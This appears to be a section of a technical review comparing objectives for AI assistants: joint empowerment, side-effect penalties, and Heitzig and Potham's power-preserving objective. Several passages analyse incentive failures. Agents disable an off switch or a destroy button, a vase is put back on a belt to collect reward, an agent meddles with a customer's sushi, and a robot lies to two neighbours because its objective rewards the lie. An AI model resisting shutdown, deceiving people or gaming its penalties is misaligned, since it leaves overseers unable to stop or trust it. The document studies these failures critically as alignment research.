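Yang and colleagues trained assistants to maximize joint empowerment, which they define as the sum of the two people's totals, J_U(π) + J_B(π). They credit the idea to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), which instead defines joint empowerment as the most information that all the agents' actions together could carry about the next state.

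The two definitions can give different values. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and flipping either one changes the light. The people at the two ends can together decide whether the light is on, so the 2020 definition gives 1 bit. If each person treats the other's switch as a coin toss, neither controls the light and the sum is zero. If each knows what the other will do, the sum is 2 bits.

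Van der Heiden and colleagues were also solving a different problem, which is that agents that train together can come to rely on their partners' habits and then fail when those habits change. To prevent this, they added joint empowerment to the task reward. In one test, where three agents had to spread out over three landmarks, the agents succeeded in 95.9% of episodes with the extra term and 80.5% with a standard method without it. Collisions fell from 53.3% to 13.3%. Agents that are close together have less room to manoeuvre, so the extra term rewarded them for keeping apart. But all three agents shared one reward, so none of them could gain at another's expense.

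Yang and colleagues tested an assistant trained on the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment in the 106 hallway layouts where an assistant trained on the user's empowerment alone had disempowered the bystander. Under the joint objective, the bystander had significantly more empowerment and earned significantly more task reward, but the user earned significantly less. In the original hallway grid, both people still had more empowerment and reward than they did with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

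It is less clear how often the bystander's empowerment rose. The main text of the 2025 version reports that it rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the other 48%, and the revision repeats these figures. But the appendix to the 2025 version counts 51 layouts (48%) where it rose and 55 (52%) where the assistant still disempowered the bystander, so the main text probably has the two percentages swapped.

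The gains were also small. The bystander's empowerment ended up 2.08% above the level with a random assistant in the 51 layouts and 0.59% below it in the other 55, for an average gain of about 0.7%. Joint empowerment therefore did little more than restore the bystander's empowerment to its level with a random assistant. The 2.08% gain is highly statistically significant, but this is weak evidence because Yang and colleagues had sorted the layouts by whether the bystander lost out during training, and a group chosen for good results will tend to show them. The comparison with the user-only objective doesn't have this problem and is better evidence that the change helped.

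### Weights and crowds

Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, and they point out that no fact determines whom an assistant should put first. With equal weights, the user may have lost more than was necessary to spare the bystander. In the earlier example with the box and the empty corner, a weight of 3% on the bystander was enough to spare them. An assistant with equal weights also spends time helping the bystander that it could have spent helping the user. Training on the same layouts with bystander weights of, say, 3%, 10% and 30% would show how much of the user's loss was needed to spare the bystander.

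Weights become harder to choose as the number of bystanders grows. With nine bystanders and equal weights, an assistant would take 1 bit from its user to give each bystander 0.2 bits, because their total gain of 1.8 bits exceeds the user's loss. Few people would buy such an assistant. If the designer uses the bystanders' average instead, the user is better protected but each bystander gets little weight. The assistant would then take 1 bit from one bystander to give its user 0.2 bits, because the average falls by only 0.11 bits. Yang and colleagues also point out that the assistant has to know what actions each bystander can take. That may be unrealistic in a hospital corridor.

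### Penalties for changing the world

A designer could instead keep the main objective and subtract a penalty for side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two choices. One is a baseline state, *s′*, which describes how things would have been if the agent had done nothing. The other is a measure, d, of how far the actual state *s* deviates from it. The agent then receives

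reward − β d(*s*; *s′*),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot takes a few extra steps to avoid breaking a vase but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(*s*; *s′*) = average over all states *x* of max(R(*s′*; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0).

R(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. It equals 1 if the agent is already at *x* and is multiplied by γ_r for every step needed. If γ_r = 1, R depends only on whether the agent can reach *x* at all. Under relative reachability, an agent that could have reached 100 states and can now reach 90 of them receives a penalty of 0.1, and one that can reach only 40 receives 0.6. A cruder penalty for being unable to return to the baseline would be 1 in both cases. The difference changed the agent's behavior in a gridworld where it had to push a box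 out of its way and could not fully undo the push in any direction. Under the cruder penalty, the agent took the short route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. Under relative reachability, the agent pushed the box to a place where it could still move the box.

The baseline can also create bad incentives. In another of these gridworlds, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would have smashed it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from that baseline. Under most of the penalties tested with this baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removes this incentive, but may miss harm that comes later. In a 2020 example, an agent leaves a house and the wind blows through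 the open door and knocks over a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to go back and close the door.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action *a* by

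Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)|,

where Q_i is the most reward the agent could go on to earn under function *i*, and ∅ means doing nothing. They divide this sum by the total of the Q_i(*s*, ∅), multiply it by a constant λ and subtract it from the task reward. Five random functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour in small gridworlds, although nobody had told the agent what counted as a side effect.

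The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for becoming more able as well as less able. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch keeps its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Their simplest version still failed the off-switch test. Suppose an auxiliary function gives one point for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 250 points and being switched off is worth almost none, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be about 250. The calculated penalty is only 1, because the agent could also do nothing now and disable the switch one step later, which is worth 249. Turner and colleagues suggest comparing the two choices after several further steps of inaction.

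Penalizing gains suits a factory robot better than an assistant. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can discourage an agent from making desirable changes, and an assistant is meant to increase what someone can do. If the auxiliary functions measured the user's abilities, the penalty would work against the user's empowerment. If the penalty's weight, λ, is too large, the agent also does nothing useful. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ as the agent runs and gives guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. For an assistant, this would presumably require someone to notice and report when a bystander has lost out.

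### Future tasks, and two problems with empowerment

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent gets an extra reward for its ability to complete a future task, averaged over many possible tasks. If the task is to reach a goal state *N* steps away, the ability is γ^*N*.

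On its own, this reward makes an agent meddle. One of their gridworlds is a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent took the dish off the belt in every episode. Krakovna and colleagues prevented this with a second, imaginary agent that does nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the imaginary one could also complete it. In a world without chance, the credit is

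min(γ^*N*, γ^*N′*),

where *N′* is the imaginary agent's distance from the goal. With γ = 0.9, a real agent 2 steps away and an imaginary one 4 steps away, the credit is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which is no more than the agent would have received for doing nothing. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, tasks that involve it earn no credit at all.

With this correction, agents that calculated the reward exactly neither took the sushi nor caused the side effects in the other tests. A neural-network version that could handle larger grids was less reliable. It interfered with the sushi in about 5% of episodes. In a puzzle with three boxes, it left an average of 1.04 boxes where it could no longer move them freely, while an agent with no extra reward left all three that way.

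Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2018, and again in 2020, that maximizing empowerment would encourage an agent to avoid irreversible actions but would also lead to interference like that in the sushi restaurant, since an uneaten dish is one more thing the agent can move. An assistant that maximizes its user's empowerment would have the same incentive to interfere. If a bystander eats the last sandwich, the user loses some control over what happens to it. Joint empowerment might make this worse, because eating the sandwich also reduces the bystander's own control over it, which would give the assistant another reason to stop the bystander from eating it.

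They also point out that a penalty for lost empowerment would miss some side effects. Suppose the agent takes the sushi off the belt and puts a vase in its place. The sushi survives, but the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. If the agent could have put either object in any of eight places, it has 3 bits of control over the surviving object whether or not it makes the swap, so the penalty is zero. Relative reachability would penalize the loss, because every state with an intact vase has become unreachable. Bystander disempowerment, D_B, has the same weakness as the empowerment penalty, because a bystander who loses access to the kitchen but gains access to an equally large storeroom has lost no bits of empowerment.

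### Who can reach what

Relative reachability can penalize harm to bystanders too lightly, because it measures what the agent can bring about, and an assistant can often undo what it does to a person. Suppose an assistant blocks a hallway with a box that it could move away in five steps. No state becomes more than five steps harder for the assistant to bring about, so with a discount factor of γ_r = 0.99, reachability falls by at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. With γ_r = 1, the penalty is zero. Yet the bystander behind the box may have gone from 2 bits of potential empowerment to none. Freezing the bystander for three steps would reduce the assistant's reachability even less, by at most 3% with γ_r = 0.99.

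The penalty works better for an assistant that can only push, because a box in a corner is then stuck for the assistant as well as for everyone else. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticizes reachability and attainable utility in general for measuring lost options from the agent's side and not as human capabilities. A designer could calculate both measures for the bystander instead, but would need a model of what the bystander can do, which joint empowerment also requires.

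*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty for which the designer does specify who might be harmed. Language-model agents could do favours for one another, some of which risked harming an absent team. Penalising this harm reduced its rate among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also did fewer of the possible favours, 70.5% compared with 77.5%, and those who had asked for help succeeded less often by the same amount, so part of the safety came from helping less. The experiment also included automatic reports of the downstream errors an edit had caused. The results suggest that these reports can lead agents to keep helping but choose safer ways to do it, which is better wherever a harmless way to help exists, as it did in the hallway grid.

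### Power as the ability to attain goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces empowerment with a different measure of power and doesn't distinguish between users and bystanders. The robot needs a list of goals that each person might have and a model of how they would behave if they had each one, but it doesn't try to work out which goals they actually have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) described an earlier version of the objective and algorithms for calculating it. The 2026 paper derives its formulas from a list of axioms.

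The calculation starts with C_h(*g*, *s*), the discounted chance that person *h* would attain goal *g* from state *s* if *g* were their goal. It is 1 if they have already attained it. Otherwise it is γ_h times the average value of C at the next step, and it is zero if events end without the goal. The person's power is

I_h(*s*) = log₂ Σ C_h(*g*, *s*)^ζ,

summed over all their possible goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more. Suppose, ignoring delays, that one person has already attained one goal and could attain any of three others with certainty. Their power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If they could instead attain any of six others half the time, it would be log₂ (1 + 6 × 0.25), or 1.32 bits.

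This measure of power fixes a fault in empowerment. When the controls for two goals are swapped, a person's empowerment stays the same, but this measure of their power over those goals drops to zero if they keep using the old controls.

Heitzig and Potham's proposal does not fully solve the problem of useless options. Its axioms require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so the result depends on how the designer groups states into goals. Control of a dial with 32 settings is worth 5 bits if each setting is a separate goal, but nothing if all 32 belong to one goal. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They consider making every single state a goal, which would remove the designer's discretion but would again value control of the useless dial at 5 bits.

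### Protecting the least powerful

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(*s*) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h(*s*)),

summed over everyone present, where ξ > 0 sets how strongly the objective opposes inequality. The table compares this with a plain sum for two people and ξ = 1.

| First person | Second person | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0 bits | 5 | −0.04 |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 | 1 |
| 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 | −0.17 |
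| 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 | −0.32 |

An assistant that maximized the sum would prefer 5 and 0 to 2 and 2, while one that maximized P would strongly prefer 2 and 2. P stays below zero as long as one person has no power, however much the other gains. Heitzig and Potham prove a more general version. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gain to *k* other people can make up for taking one person's last bit, provided that *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects a person against gains to one other person but not to two, because raising both of them above 2 bits would outweigh the loss. Protecting a person against gains to 99 others would require a ξ of about 6.6.

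The formula protects the person with the least power, who may not be the one about to lose it. Suppose the user is trapped, the bystander has 2 bits, and the assistant can free the user only by blocking the bystander's hallway. If freeing the user would give them 3 bits, P rises from −0.32 to −0.17, so the assistant blocks the hallway and the bystander drops to 0 bits. If the box could go in an empty corner instead, both people could have power, and the assistant would put it there. P therefore prevents avoidable harm in this example, as joint empowerment does, but it does not always stop the assistant from disempowering a bystander.

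Two more steps turn P into behaviour. Long-term power is

L(*s*) = −log₂ of the average of [Σ γ_r^*k* 2^(−ηP(S_*k*))]^ρ,

where S_*k* is the state *k* steps later. A larger η gives more weight to the periods when P is lowest, and a larger ρ makes the robot more averse to uncertainty. The robot scores each action by Q(*s*, *a*) = −log₂ of the average of 2^(−L) at the next state, and chooses it with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ). It favours good actions without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham want this softness because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximized it fully might drive those to extremes.

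People who pay for an assistant may not want one that treats them like everybody else. One suggestion for them, in an appendix, is to use the measure as a limit. The robot could help its user by any method, as long as its actions left long-term power at least as high as it would be if P stayed at its present level. If both people start with 2 bits, this forbids permanently blocking the hallway for the user's benefit. It permits the swap in the previous example because the limit applies to the total, not to each person.

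### What the objective implies in toy models

Heitzig and Potham prove four results about behaviour, each for a small model with one person and a robot.

In this model, a person is e^b times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular wrong one, where *b* measures how carefully they choose. The robot would limit the menu to about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, while one that maximized potential empowerment would offer as many as possible. With *b* = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot still offers 19 options, and the person picks a wrong one 47% of the time. With five options they would be wrong only 17% of the time, but their power would be 1.8 bits instead of 2.4. Many people would find the shorter menu more useful, which suggests that ζ should be higher than 2 when mistakes are serious.

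The robot may also ask for confirmation. Suppose a person orders A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If a confirmation doesn't match the order, they start again. With γ_h = 0.99, their capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. More questions would prevent a few more errors but take too much time. This result assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's power at that moment.

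If the robot can bind itself to a plan, it does best by committing to the actions it would have taken anyway, because the person can then plan around them. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person and a robot that always takes the best action. It also assumes that the robot can convey its whole plan, which Heitzig and Potham say will generally be impossible.

Heitzig and Potham's last result concerns a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. The pause button gives the person an additional choice, worth 1 bit, but they lose the robot's help while it is paused. Destroying the robot ends its help permanently. They conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, unless it expects the person to pause it too often or its help is worth too much. In their numerical example, the robot's help raises the person's power from 90 bits to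 100, and the robot keeps the pause button if the chance of being paused at each step is below about 1 in 11.

That threshold seems to rest on a mistake. With one person, the objective uses 2^(−ξηI), but the appendix uses I^(−ξη), which makes the loss of 10 bits look much less serious. Under the objective's own formula, with ξη = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, the robot would keep the button only if the chance were below about 1 in 1,000. If its help were worth only 2 bits, the limit would be about 1 in 3. Correcting the formula doesn't change the direction of the result, but it means that a robot people depended on heavily would tolerate hardly any pausing. This is a serious drawback, because very capable robots are the ones people would most need to be able to stop.

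### What its designers expect without proof

Heitzig and Potham also hypothesise that the robot will follow social norms that help people attain their goals, split resources equally in most cases, and give someone a dangerous tool only if it believes that they will probably not hurt themselves. The equal split follows from the formula for P if each unit of a resource adds the same number of bits. The other two behaviours depend on how well the robot's model predicts people.

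Heitzig and Potham also expect some side effects from their objective. The robot could gain power faster than the people it serves. For example, if it does research and shares its findings, it may be the only one able to understand some of them. The objective has no term for the robot's own power, so it would not penalize the widening gap. People could also come to depend on the robot, and pausing it would then harm them more. To discourage this dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as if it might break down at any step, or even turn against people.

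The robot might also deceive people about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each attain more of their goals if both shared their tools, but each expects the other not to share. The robot could tell each that the other has already agreed to share. If both believed it and shared, their measured power would rise, so the objective would reward the lie. Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total power. The neighbours might still object to the deception if they discovered it. As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's own model predicts. The robot would then have to estimate people's beliefs, although the objective was meant to avoid the need to estimate their goals.
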